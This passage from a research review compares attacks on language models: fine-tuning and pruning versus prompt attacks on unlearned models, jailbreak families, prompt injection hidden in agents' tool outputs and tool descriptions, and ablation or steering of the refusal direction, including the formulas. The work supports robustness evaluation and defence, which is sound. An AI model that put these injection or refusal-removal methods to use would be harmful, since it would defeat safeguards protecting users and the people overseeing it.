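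Three principal components explained 89% of the variance in the table of 65 models and 11 attacks. Che and colleagues took this as a sign that different attacks exploit models "via related mechanisms". Yet when they discuss the correlations, they conclude that tampering attacks and prompt attacks work through different mechanisms, and therefore argue for running both. Casper (2025), one of the paper's authors, put the point more cautiously in the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, saying that the attacks "don't seem to be doing completely orthogonal or different things".

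The results do support that weaker claim. If the eleven attacks were unrelated and had equal variance, three components would explain little more than 27% of the variance in a large sample. They explained 89%, so the attacks overlap a lot. But much of that overlap could come from the five prompt attacks alone. These correlate so strongly that they take up roughly one component, which leaves two for the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks. The first component did separate those two fine-tuning attacks from all the others. As the paper describes it, the analysis didn't rescale the columns, so the attacks with the most variable results had the most influence.

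### Fine-tuning as an upper estimate

For each model, the researchers compared the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks, one with LoRA and one full, with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as prompting on 64 of the 65 models.

They then tried a harder test, using an unpublished prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Only the authors affiliated with the institute could see the attack. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Most tampering attacks correlated less strongly with the institute's attack than with the public prompt attacks, but pruning and benign fine-tuning still clearly correlated with it.

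A result like 64 out of 65 can occur without any correlation between the attacks. Suppose fine-tuning recovered exactly 40 points from every model, and prompt attacks recovered anything from 0 to 35. Fine-tuning would beat the prompt attacks every time, but its results wouldn't show which models were weak against prompts. An evaluator could still use the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of the worst that a prompt might do, but not to rank the models.

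Fine-tuning also took less compute. The gradient-guided searches took at least 2,560 forward passes through the model, while the paper reports between 1 and 16 for each fine-tuning attack. (Its settings include some runs of 25 and 50 training steps, so that range doesn't seem to cover every run.) In one setting, a single training step on 64 passages raised accuracy by more than 25 points on six of the eight best checkpoints. The passages came from the harmless part of the biology collection, so the model can hardly have learned the answers from them and must already have had the knowledge in its weights.

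TAR was the only method that held up against fine-tuning, with just one of nine settings raising its accuracy by more than ten points. But its poor fluency makes this hard to count as a success. The weighting also nearly removes TAR from the analysis. Together, the 17 GradDiff and TAR checkpoints count about as much as two models with a perfect unlearning score. This is a reasonable way to keep broken models from driving the results, but it leaves few models that differ much in how well they resist fine-tuning, which makes any correlation with fine-tuning harder to detect.

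### Predicting the worst prompt attack

Che and colleagues also tested directly whether the results of a few attacks could predict how much the most successful prompt attack would recover from a model. They fitted a linear regression to the models from all but one unlearning method, used it to predict the results for the models left out, and repeated this for every method. This resembles what an evaluator faces when a model arrives with a new defence.

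With four prompt attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77. When the four could include tampering attacks, the correlation rose to 0.83. Tampering results didn't consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack, presumably because the prompt attacks already predict one another well.

The improvement may be partly an artefact of selection, because each figure comes from the best set of four predictors the researchers found. They held out each of the six prompt attacks (including the institute's) in turn, which left five possible sets. Adding six tampering attacks raises the number to 330. The best of 330 sets will usually beat the best of 5 even if the extra attacks contain no useful information.

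The paper also notes that each of its five best sets of three predictors contained a tampering attack. But five sets drawn at random would all contain one about 62% of the time, because 200 of the 220 possible sets of three from the twelve attacks include one.

Che and colleagues argue that the test, if anything, understates the value of tampering. The two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, correlate at 0.88, so an evaluator who has already run one can predict the other's results fairly well. A new real-world attack might be much less like the known ones, and tampering results could then help more. That may be right, but this experiment can't show it because its prompt attacks resemble each other.

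Tampering results predicted less well when the questions changed, even though all the models came from the same original. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio correlated at 0.64 with scores on the institute's own test of dangerous biology skills. The researchers subtracted the part of each model's score on the institute's test that WMDP-Bio accuracy predicted, then checked whether tampering results on WMDP-Bio could account for the remainder. The correlations were weak for every attack except pruning and benign fine-tuning.

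### Is robustness low-dimensional?

According to the paper, resistance to these attacks lies on a "low-dimensional robustness subspace". If that holds more widely, an evaluator could run three well-chosen attacks and skip the other eight. A single robustness score still wouldn't be justified, because resistance varies along three dimensions.

The number of dimensions also depends on which tests are included. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed a single benchmark of harmful requests in several languages and found one dominant factor, whose eigenvalue (the variance it captures) was more than seven times that of the next. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight more varied benchmarks and needed three factors. Refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 with a factor behind two other benchmarks, but only at 0.01 with the third factor. A table of mostly similar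 attacks will therefore look low-dimensional, and nearly half of the attacks in the 65-model experiment were universal prompts.

Eight methods are also a small sample. If each method counts as one unit, the 95% confidence interval around the lowest correlation between prompt attacks, 0.78, runs from about 0.17 to 0.96. Some of the correlation may come from how far training had progressed. If later checkpoints resist every attack better because they have had more unlearning training, the results for all eleven attacks will be correlated regardless of what each attack does inside the network.

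All 65 models share a base model as well, and newer evidence suggests that this matters. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to small models from 75 pretraining runs, which covered 25 collections of training text with three random seeds each. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Two models from the same run, which differed only in the order of their safety-training examples, had failure rates that correlated at 0.984 across the prompts. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from different runs on the same text, and only a little further, to 0.779, for models pretrained on different text.

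These are correlations between models across prompts, so they don't measure how attack surfaces relate. But the same study also attributed 49% of the variance in models' overall failure rates to the training text, 32% to the pretraining run, and 19% to the order of the safety-training examples, all with wide intervals. An experiment on descendants of one model holds the training text and pretraining run constant. Such an experiment can compare the effects of eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently. The correlations among unrelated models could be higher or lower.

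Finally, recovering knowledge differs from undoing refusal. An unlearned model that picks the wrong answer may have lost the knowledge or lost access to it, whereas a model that refuses usually has the knowledge and declines to give it, so pruning could easily disturb one and barely affect the other. Multiple choice is limited even as a measure of knowledge. Fan and colleagues criticise the experiment for relying on it, and found that such tests often overstate how well unlearning has worked because they don't measure what a model writes in its own words.

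### The nine-model refusal experiment

To test refusal, Che and colleagues took nine existing models from the Llama-3-8B-Instruct family. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests, and several of these had extra training against attacks. The ninth had been fine-tuned to comply with everything. They again ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks, and an automated judge scored the replies.

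The top three components explained 96% of the variance, but they would have explained at least 37.5% whatever the data, because nine models can produce at most eight components once the columns are centred. The first component had the same sign for all eleven attacks, but this may not reflect a single property. The researchers measured how much each attack increased compliance, and a model that already complies can't become much more compliant under any attack. One such model among the nine could make all the columns correlate.

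The fine-tuning attacks beat the best of the five prompt attacks on every model except the uncensored one. They didn't usually beat Cascade, an unpublished multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs, although tampering results correlated with Cascade's. The comparison covered only nine models, so the lack of a clear correlation between tampering and the ordinary prompt attacks is very weak evidence either way. The best evidence that tampering and prompt results correlate is therefore about unlearning, and the question remained open for refusal.

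### What later studies have added

The experiment included no quantization or decoding attacks. Pruning is the closest to quantization, since both compress a model, but it removed 15% of the weights rather than rounding all of them. The two activation attacks also aren't quite the same as steering with a fixed refusal direction.

Fan and colleagues came closest to filling the gap. They applied twelve unlearning methods to the same base model and tested the results with jailbreak prompts, fine-tuning and quantization, which covers three of the five surfaces. Which family of methods looked stronger under fine-tuning depended on the data used. Methods that push the model's output away from its original answers generally held up better after retraining on part of the forgotten text, while methods that scramble its activations held up better after fine-tuning for an unrelated task.

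Fan and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreak prompts followed resistance to retraining on the forgotten subject more closely than resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. In Che and colleagues' 65-model experiment, by contrast, benign fine-tuning grouped with prompt attacks, and fine-tuning on biology stood apart. The choice of text may explain part of this difference. Che and colleagues' benign attack used Wikipedia text, the same source that the unlearning methods had trained on as material to retain, so it may have disturbed the models less than a new task would. The two studies also used different sets of methods and scored answers differently. Until someone separates these causes, it isn't safe to say which kind of fine-tuning is the better stand-in for a prompt attack.

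Other studies have tested smaller combinations of attacks. *RepSelect* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method, compared fine-tuning with 4-bit and 8-bit quantization on unlearned models and found no attack stronger than fine-tuning on text about the forgotten subject. This fits the finding that fine-tuning gives an upper estimate, and extends it to quantization for one base model. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) put 150 unlearned models through both 4-bit quantization and retraining to find out which measures of unlearning are reliable, not to correlate the two attacks. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) tested prompt attacks, retraining, and prefill attacks built from 15 or 20 tokens of a correct answer.

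*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compared three attacks on refusal in two model families: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and removal of the refusal direction. All three brought harmful compliance close to the maximum, so we can't tell from the scores which models resist better. Supervised fine-tuning damaged the models' other abilities most. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three prompt attacks on seven models under different system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message). It kept quantization fixed and varied temperature only in a separate test.

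As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested all five surfaces on the same models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that there is little infrastructure for tampering tests and that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models don't include any. Part of the gap could be filled with fairly little work. Che and colleagues released 64 of their checkpoints under the name LLM GAT, so another team could make 4-bit copies, vary the sampling settings, and add the results to the same table. That would show how quantization and decoding relate to the eleven attacks on unlearned versions of one model, though a comparable test of refusal would need many more than nine models.

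## Prompt attacks and how much they disagree with one another

Across 65 versions of one model, Che and colleagues found correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 between different prompt attacks. If that held for all models, one good prompt attack could replace the rest. But prompt attacks agree much less in experiments on models from different developers. In one experiment, moving the same malicious text to a different part of the prompt changed the order of nearly half of all pairs of models.

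### The main families

Optimised suffixes and rewriting are two of the main families of prompt attack. Automated searches such as GCG produce the suffixes, while rewriting attacks such as PAIR use another language model to rephrase the request. Role-play attacks place the request inside a story or give the model a character to play. Encoding attacks disguise the request as a puzzle or cipher that the model has to work out.

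The user is the attacker in these four families but the victim in the fifth, indirect prompt injection. This attack targets agents, which are models that read files, emails and web pages and act through software tools. The attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read. The instruction may look innocent. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), it tells an email assistant to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read. Resisting these attacks depends less on recognising harmful requests than on identifying whose instructions to follow.

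*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by the weakness in training that they exploit. Role-play creates a conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Encodings use formats the model learned to read but safety training barely covered, and optimised suffixes exploit the model's sensitivity to unusual inputs. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) likewise argues that different attacks act at different stages of a model's processing. If this is right, a developer could fix one weakness without fixing the others. But a classification can't show whether models that resist one type of attack also resist another.

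### Thirty attacks on ten models

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into working code, then ran every attack on ten models with the same harmful requests and the same judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had an average ASR of 29.5%, but six attacks never worked on it and one worked 94% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the same company, looked much safer, with an average of 9.1% and fifteen attacks that never worked, but an attack that hides the request in a multi-step puzzle worked 82% of the time.

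The models differed in general robustness. No attack scored below 50% on the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. But the most effective kind of attack also varied from model to model. Attacks that present the request as code or a formal specification averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. On GPT-5.1, generating many candidate prompts worked better than refining a prompt in response to the model's replies (50.9% against 26.8%), but on GPT-4 refinement worked better (71.5% against 45.0%).

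Some of this disagreement may come from how the attacks were run. Fang and colleagues ran each attack with default settings matched to its original paper. Most of those papers had targeted GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so an attack that fails on a newer model may only need retuning. The attacks' budgets also differed, and Nguyen, Menon and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts alone reversed the ranking of a role-play attack and a rewriting attack.

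The pattern persists in more recent models, at much lower rates. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried a single persuasive rewrite of each request, with no feedback or search. This succeeded 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1, within a percentage point of the success rate for a full search over many rewrites. The rate was 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5. The strongest attack wasn't the same for every model.

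### Identical text in two places

Besides the user's request, an agent's prompt contains a description of each available tool and the output of every tool the agent has used. Someone who controls a tool can hide instructions in the description or the output. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a poisoned description can work even if the agent never uses the tool, because the model reads all the descriptions before choosing a tool. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) includes 50 test cases in which a poisoned description causes the model to misuse a different, legitimate tool.

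In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured how much the location of malicious text matters. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated banking, Slack, travel and workspace tasks. The malicious text claimed that a workplace policy required the agent to complete an extra step first, which was the attacker's goal. They added the same text to either the tool's output or its description, and a program checked whether the agent had carried out the step.

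They tested 13 models from six providers. On average, the two locations were about equally dangerous, with an ASR of 37.5% for tool outputs and 31.5% for descriptions. Individual models could be far weaker in one place than in the other:

| Model | ASR through tool output | ASR through tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Ministral-3B | 16.6% | 19.8% |
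| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |

Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the two locations. The other 43 kept their order, so the Kendall correlation is $(43-35)/78 \approx 0.10$. Within individual suites, the share of pairs that changed order ranged from 38.5% for travel to 57.7% for workspace.

Gemini-3-Flash accounts for much of this. It had the second-lowest ASR through tool outputs and the highest through descriptions, so its order relative to 11 of the other 12 models reversed. Without it, the Kendall correlation is about 0.27. Thirteen models are also too few for a precise estimate. Two unrelated rankings of 13 models would give a correlation between about −0.41 and 0.41 in 95% of cases, so the true figure could be zero or moderately positive. The researchers also ran 403 pairs of user task and attack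 on five of the models and only 175 on the other eight. Because they matched the tests within each model but not across models, the gap between a model's two rates is more trustworthy than its rank.

A tester who checked only tool outputs would seriously misjudge two models. For each model in each suite, Sakib and colleagues subtracted the tool-output rate from the higher of the model's two rates. The mean difference was 9.1 points, but the median was only 1.4. Gemini-3-Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4) account for most of the mean, which falls to 2.1 points without them. Even the smaller figures may be partly noise, since choosing the higher of two uncertain rates tends to inflate the difference. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 were also the only models with an ASR below 10% through tool outputs, so a buyer relying on that test would probably have chosen one of them.

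For each model, the researchers then used three suites to predict which location would be weaker in the fourth. They were right in 76.9% of the 52 cases, with a 95% interval of 59.6% to 92.3%. Always guessing the tool output would have been right in 31 cases, or 60%. A model's weaker location therefore seems to carry over from one kind of task to another, but 13 models are too few to establish this firmly. Results from other model families gave no useful prediction.

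Training may explain why models differ. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), providers train models to trust instructions from the developer and the user more than text from tools. A model could learn to distrust tool outputs without learning to distrust tool descriptions as much, which would fit GPT-5.4's results. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) suggests that a model may instead come to treat tool output as authoritative because tools are usually right in training examples, which would fit GPT-4.1's results. Sakib and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

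They repeated the experiment with four models in a simpler set-up. Gemini-3-Flash was again more vulnerable through descriptions, and GPT-4.1 through tool outputs. But Llama-3.3-70B, which had been more vulnerable through outputs, was now more vulnerable through descriptions, with an ASR of 75% compared with 25% through outputs. The main experiment also used only one malicious text. Rewording it produced ASRs from 21.7% to 58.3% on a few models that were vulnerable through descriptions, so a different text might have ranked the models differently.

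The researchers also tested three defences, using three models and the banking tasks:

| Defence | ASR through tool output | ASR through tool description | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking where tool output begins and ends | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Filtering the list of tools | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

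Only the filter protected against attacks in both tool outputs and tool descriptions. It works by withholding tools from the agent, which also explains why the agent completed fewer than half as many of the users' tasks. Repeating the user's request helped against attacks in tool outputs but not in tool descriptions, so a defence that works in one location can fail in another even when the attack text is identical.

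### Where hidden instructions do produce a common order

Other experiments on hidden instructions look much more like a single scale of robustness. In a competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded between 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

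If models differed only in general robustness, any attack that beat the most robust model would beat all the others. These results come fairly close to that. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found a similar pattern in agents that browse the web. Attacks that beat GPT-5 worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that beat DeepSeek-R1. Some of the transfer in the competition may come from participants who adapted a successful attack on one model for another.

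This is consistent with the results from AgentDojo. The competition always hid the malicious text in outside content that the agent reads as it works, such as a web page, a file or a tool's output. Sakib and colleagues saw the ranking of models change when they moved the text from that content to the tool descriptions. The ranking could be fairly stable for outside content but different for tool descriptions.

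An attack's success also depends on the software that connects the model to its tools. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took attacks that had succeeded in one such program and replayed them in two others, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Only 102 of 456 replays succeeded (22.4%). Part of the drop was inevitable because some of these attacks would have failed on a second try even in the original program. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks sometimes failed when rerun on the same model. Still, although GPT-4o-mini was far more vulnerable than Claude Haiku 4.5 in the original program, the attacks that succeeded against it there carried over to Claude Code no more often (18.9% against 28.0%, with wide intervals).

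### The effect of an ordinary system prompt

The same attack on the same model can give very different results when the system prompt changes. Park and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with three attacks: a rewriting attack (PAIR), an optimised suffix (LAA), and an attack that gradually modifies prompts written by people (AutoDAN). They created each attack without a system prompt, then sent the same text to the model under five system prompts that each described a personality and didn't mention safety. Without an attack, no model fulfilled any of the 50 harmful requests under any of the five system prompts.

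The suffix attack's ASR on Llama-2-7B was 2% without a system prompt and 58% with one describing a conscientious, well-organised person. But AutoDAN's ASR on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2% when the system prompt described an agreeable person. At least one of the five prompts raised the ASR in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. Many of those rises were only a few points, which means little with 50 requests and five chances to exceed the baseline.

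The jump from 2% to 58% came from a small sample, but the ASR rose almost as much on the full collection of 520 requests, from 1.5% to 53.9%. Fifteen everyday role descriptions from a public collection had a similar effect, producing ASRs from 10% to 86% on the same model. But on two other collections of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B stayed at 0% under every personality prompt. Those tests used a judge that looks for refusal phrases, but the judge can't explain the difference, since the ASR rose from 2% to 56% on the original 50 requests with the same judge. The effect must depend on the requests as well as on the model and the attack.

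The system prompts changed the models' scores much more than their order. Under the suffix attack, the ranking without a system prompt has a Kendall correlation of 0.76 to 0.90 with the ranking under each personality. This is partly because the seven models' ASRs already ranged from 2% to 98%, so even a large change rarely moved one model past another. Switching attacks changed the order more. Without a system prompt, the correlation is 0.62 between PAIR and LAA, 0.52 between PAIR and AutoDAN, and 0.29 between LAA and AutoDAN. Mistral-7B was the second most vulnerable of the seven to PAIR and the most vulnerable to LAA, with a 98% ASR, but AutoDAN succeeded on it only 8% of the time.

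Park and colleagues also looked for a trace of these shifts inside the network. They recorded the activations of Llama-2-13B just before it began each reply to the suffix attack, for 50 requests under six conditions. They then fitted a simple classifier,

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and $w$ and $b$ are learned from the 300 outcomes. The vector $w$ defines a direction, and $w \cdot h$ measures how far along it a given prompt has moved the model. Given one successful and one failed attack, the classifier scored the successful one higher about 97% of the time. The average position under each system prompt correlated at 0.94 with the ASR under that prompt.

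The 0.94 correlation is limited evidence because it rests on a handful of system prompts, and the classifier was trained on the same outcomes that make up the ASRs. A better test applied the direction to the fifteen everyday roles, which weren't used to train the classifier. The correlation fell to 0.61, still too high to attribute to chance. Different system prompts may therefore weaken refusal in a partly shared way. The paper doesn't claim that position along this direction causes refusal, since the experiment measured the activations without changing them. This analysis also used only one attack, so it can't show whether a rewritten request and an optimised suffix move the model's activations in the same direction.

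### How related models can agree when others don't

A simple model of the scores shows how prompt attacks can agree closely in one experiment and hardly at all in another. Suppose the ASR of attack $a$ on model $m$ is

$$\text{ASR}_{ma} = \mu + \theta_m + \beta_a + \gamma_{ma}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\theta_m$ is the model's general weakness, $\beta_a$ is the attack's general strength, and $\gamma_{ma}$ is whatever is peculiar to that model and attack. If the peculiar parts are independent and equally variable, two attacks will correlate across models at

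$$r = \frac{V_\theta}{V_\theta + V_\gamma}$$

where $V_\theta$ and $V_\gamma$ are the variances of the general and peculiar parts. If general weakness has a standard deviation of 18 points and the peculiar part 6, the correlation is $324/360 = 0.9$. Swap the two figures and it is 0.1, although the ASRs under each attack are just as spread out as before.

The 65 related models probably resemble the first case. Their training had removed the unwanted knowledge to very different degrees, which makes $V_\theta$ large. They also shared a base model, and every prompt attack added its text to the question, which should keep $V_\gamma$ small. By contrast, the 13 agents came from six providers with different training methods, and the experiment moved the text between two parts of the prompt to which a model may give different weight.

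Direct evidence shows that models with shared ancestry differ less in which attacks work best on them. Chang and colleagues also compared 91 jailbreak templates on their identically trained small models. The most effective template on one model was also the most effective on the other 67% of the time when both came from the same pretraining run, and 27% of the time when they came from separate runs on the same text. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on the first model, the order reversed on the second in 2.2% of cases for models from the same run and 25.3% for models from separate runs. If the gap between two attacks is nearly the same on every model, the models must rank in nearly the same order under both.

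A developer comparing successive versions of one model can therefore rely on a small set of prompt attacks more safely than a buyer comparing models from several companies. Such a small set may still be unreliable for comparing different models from the same developer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that models from the same provider tend to have similar weaknesses, and the three Mistral models in the AgentDojo experiment kept their order when the malicious text moved. But among the five OpenAI models, six of the ten pairs changed order.

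## Activation steering and the internal direction behind refusal

Models can rank differently under two prompt attacks even if both attacks work the same way inside each model. Researchers have looked for a common mechanism in models' activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing one direction from a chat model's activations made it answer harmful requests, and that adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. If every attack works by weakening the activations along this direction, robustness on different surfaces has a common cause. But later studies have found several such directions, and some prompt attacks seem to act on different ones.

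### Estimating and removing the direction

The usual method is to run a model on harmful and harmless requests, record its activations at one layer and one token position, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harm}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{safe}}} h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations for request $x$, and $D_{\text{harm}}$ and $D_{\text{safe}}$ are the two sets of requests. Dividing $r$ by its length gives a direction $\hat{r}$ of length 1, and the projection $\hat{r} \cdot h$ measures how far along it a request lies. Steering can then use this direction in two ways:

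$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{r} \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

The left-hand formula adds the direction, or subtracts it if $\alpha$ is negative. The right-hand formula removes it completely, so the new projection is zero.

Suppose a model had only two activations per layer, with an average of (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8). The average projection is 6.4 for harmful requests and 1.4 for harmless ones. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the projection is above 4. A harmful request with activations (5, 5) has a projection of 7, so the model refuses it. Subtracting 5 units of the direction changes the activations to (2, 1), with a projection of 2, and the model complies. Removing the direction from the original activations changes them to (0.8, −0.6), where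 the projection is zero. Adding 5 units to a harmless request with activations (1, 1) changes them to (4, 5), and the model refuses.

Real activations are much longer lists, with up to 5,120 numbers in the models that Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They write that researchers commonly subtract the direction at a single layer but remove it at every layer.

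Researchers still use the formula, but they don't always sort the requests in the same way. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares requests that the model refused with requests that it didn't, whatever their content. Sorting by harm instead may produce a direction that reflects both dangerous subject matter and the decision to refuse.

### From one direction to several

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent instead of averaging to find a direction that controls refusal when added or removed, and whose removal changes little else. On seven models, removing this direction weakened refusal about as much as removing the averaged direction, but lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, about 40% less.

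They then searched for several directions at once. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions, and any mixture with positive weights also controlled refusal. Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can combine them. Removing one direction often weakened another in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that could each be removed without changing the others at any layer, and found several, although each was generally less effective than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, removing four or more of these worked better than removing the averaged direction. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) also reports a higher ASR from removing several related directions.

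This is good evidence that refusal has some redundancy. There may be more mechanisms than it shows, since Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions towards the same target replies.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of tasks the model can't perform, and of questions too vague to answer. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of the directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any one of them made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. Most refusal rates in the main results were above 90%, which left little room for differences between directions, but weaker steering produced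 the same broad pattern.

Removing the directions showed much clearer differences between them. Removing the direction for general safety refusals made Qwen-7B comply with only 12.5% of the harmful requests it had refused, Llama-3-8B with 14.1% and Gemma-2-9B with 1.8%. Removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all eleven kinds of request gave 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. Averaging over many kinds of request probably cancels out what is peculiar to each and keeps what they share. A low attack success rate under steering may therefore mean only that the attacker estimated the direction from the wrong requests.

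### Why a shared direction could connect attack surfaces

In the two-dimensional example, the harmful request had a projection of 7 and the model refused anything above 4, which leaves a margin of 3. Suppose a disguised wording lowers the projection by 2, and a steering vector that a developer added for another purpose also lowers it by 2. Neither change is enough alone, but together they lower the projection to 3 and the model complies. Fine-tuning or rounding errors from quantization could also shrink the margin. If this account is right, steering that hardly changes how often the model refuses direct harmful requests could still make prompt attacks much more successful.

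Goyal and Daumé (2026) found this pattern in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*. They steered four small models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They compared five ways of finding a steering vector from 256 examples, and built in a safeguard: the training either included harmful requests that the model should still refuse, or protected a separate direction for genuine refusals. They then put 25 jailbreak texts in front of 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 attacks in all. These are the results for the difference-in-means method, with harm judged by Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content:

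| Model | Harmless but alarming requests answered | ASR, direct requests | ASR, with jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 3% → 7% | 45% → 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 12% → 14% | 40% → 56% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 5% → 13% | 8% → 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 8% → 4% | 40% → 56% |

The attack success rate with jailbreak text rose by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method. A developer who checked only direct requests would have missed most of the damage. Goyal and Daumé also compared activations in Qwen-2.5-7B and found that the jailbreak texts had moved the activations for harmful requests close to those for harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer the harmless requests will tend to make it more willing to answer the disguised harmful ones too.

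The result from one of the five methods is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single direction controls refusal. This method makes the steering vector perpendicular to the direction for genuine refusals, so removing the vector shouldn't change a request's projection on that direction. The jailbreak ASR on Llama-3.1-8B still rose by 25 points. Later layers may mix the two directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues' finding about perpendicular directions suggests. Or the estimated refusal direction may have captured only part of what makes the model refuse.

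In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong and colleagues tested how steering combines with stronger prompt attacks. The attackers couldn't see or control the steering. An automated attack that combines several persuasion techniques succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 77% of the time without steering, 95% after the researchers steered the model towards compliance, and 88.75% after they steered it towards producing JSON. The success rates of two other automated attacks rose from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34% under compliance steering, but these tests used only 50 requests, so the differences of five and seven replies could be chance.

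The compliance result isn't very surprising, because the researchers made that vector by reversing a direction that separates refusals from compliant replies. The JSON result is more informative, because a data format doesn't require a model to refuse less. Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of the reply, where a refusal normally begins. They also report that about 60% of steered harmful requests crossed to the harmless side of a boundary in a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the activations. This figure is weaker evidence, because t-SNE keeps similar points together but distorts larger distances.

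Another possible explanation for both studies' results is that steering disrupts models generally, and refusal is one of the first behaviours to degrade. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering along even random directions weakened safeguards. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to rely more on documents in the prompt, which has nothing to do with refusal. The models then answered ordinary questions about as well as before, but irrelevant documents misled them more often. The loss of robustness may therefore be a general effect of steering rather than evidence that all attacks act on the refusal direction.

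*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) provides more direct evidence for a common mechanism. For each of many types of prompt attack, the researchers averaged the difference between a model's activations with and without the attack, which gave a "jailbreak vector". The vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. The researchers then reran successful attacks while subtracting vectors built from the same or other types from the model's activations. On the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 100% to less than 5%, whereas subtracting a random vector of the same length left it between 57% and 71%. Even a vector built from meaningless optimised suffixes stopped attacks written in ordinary language.

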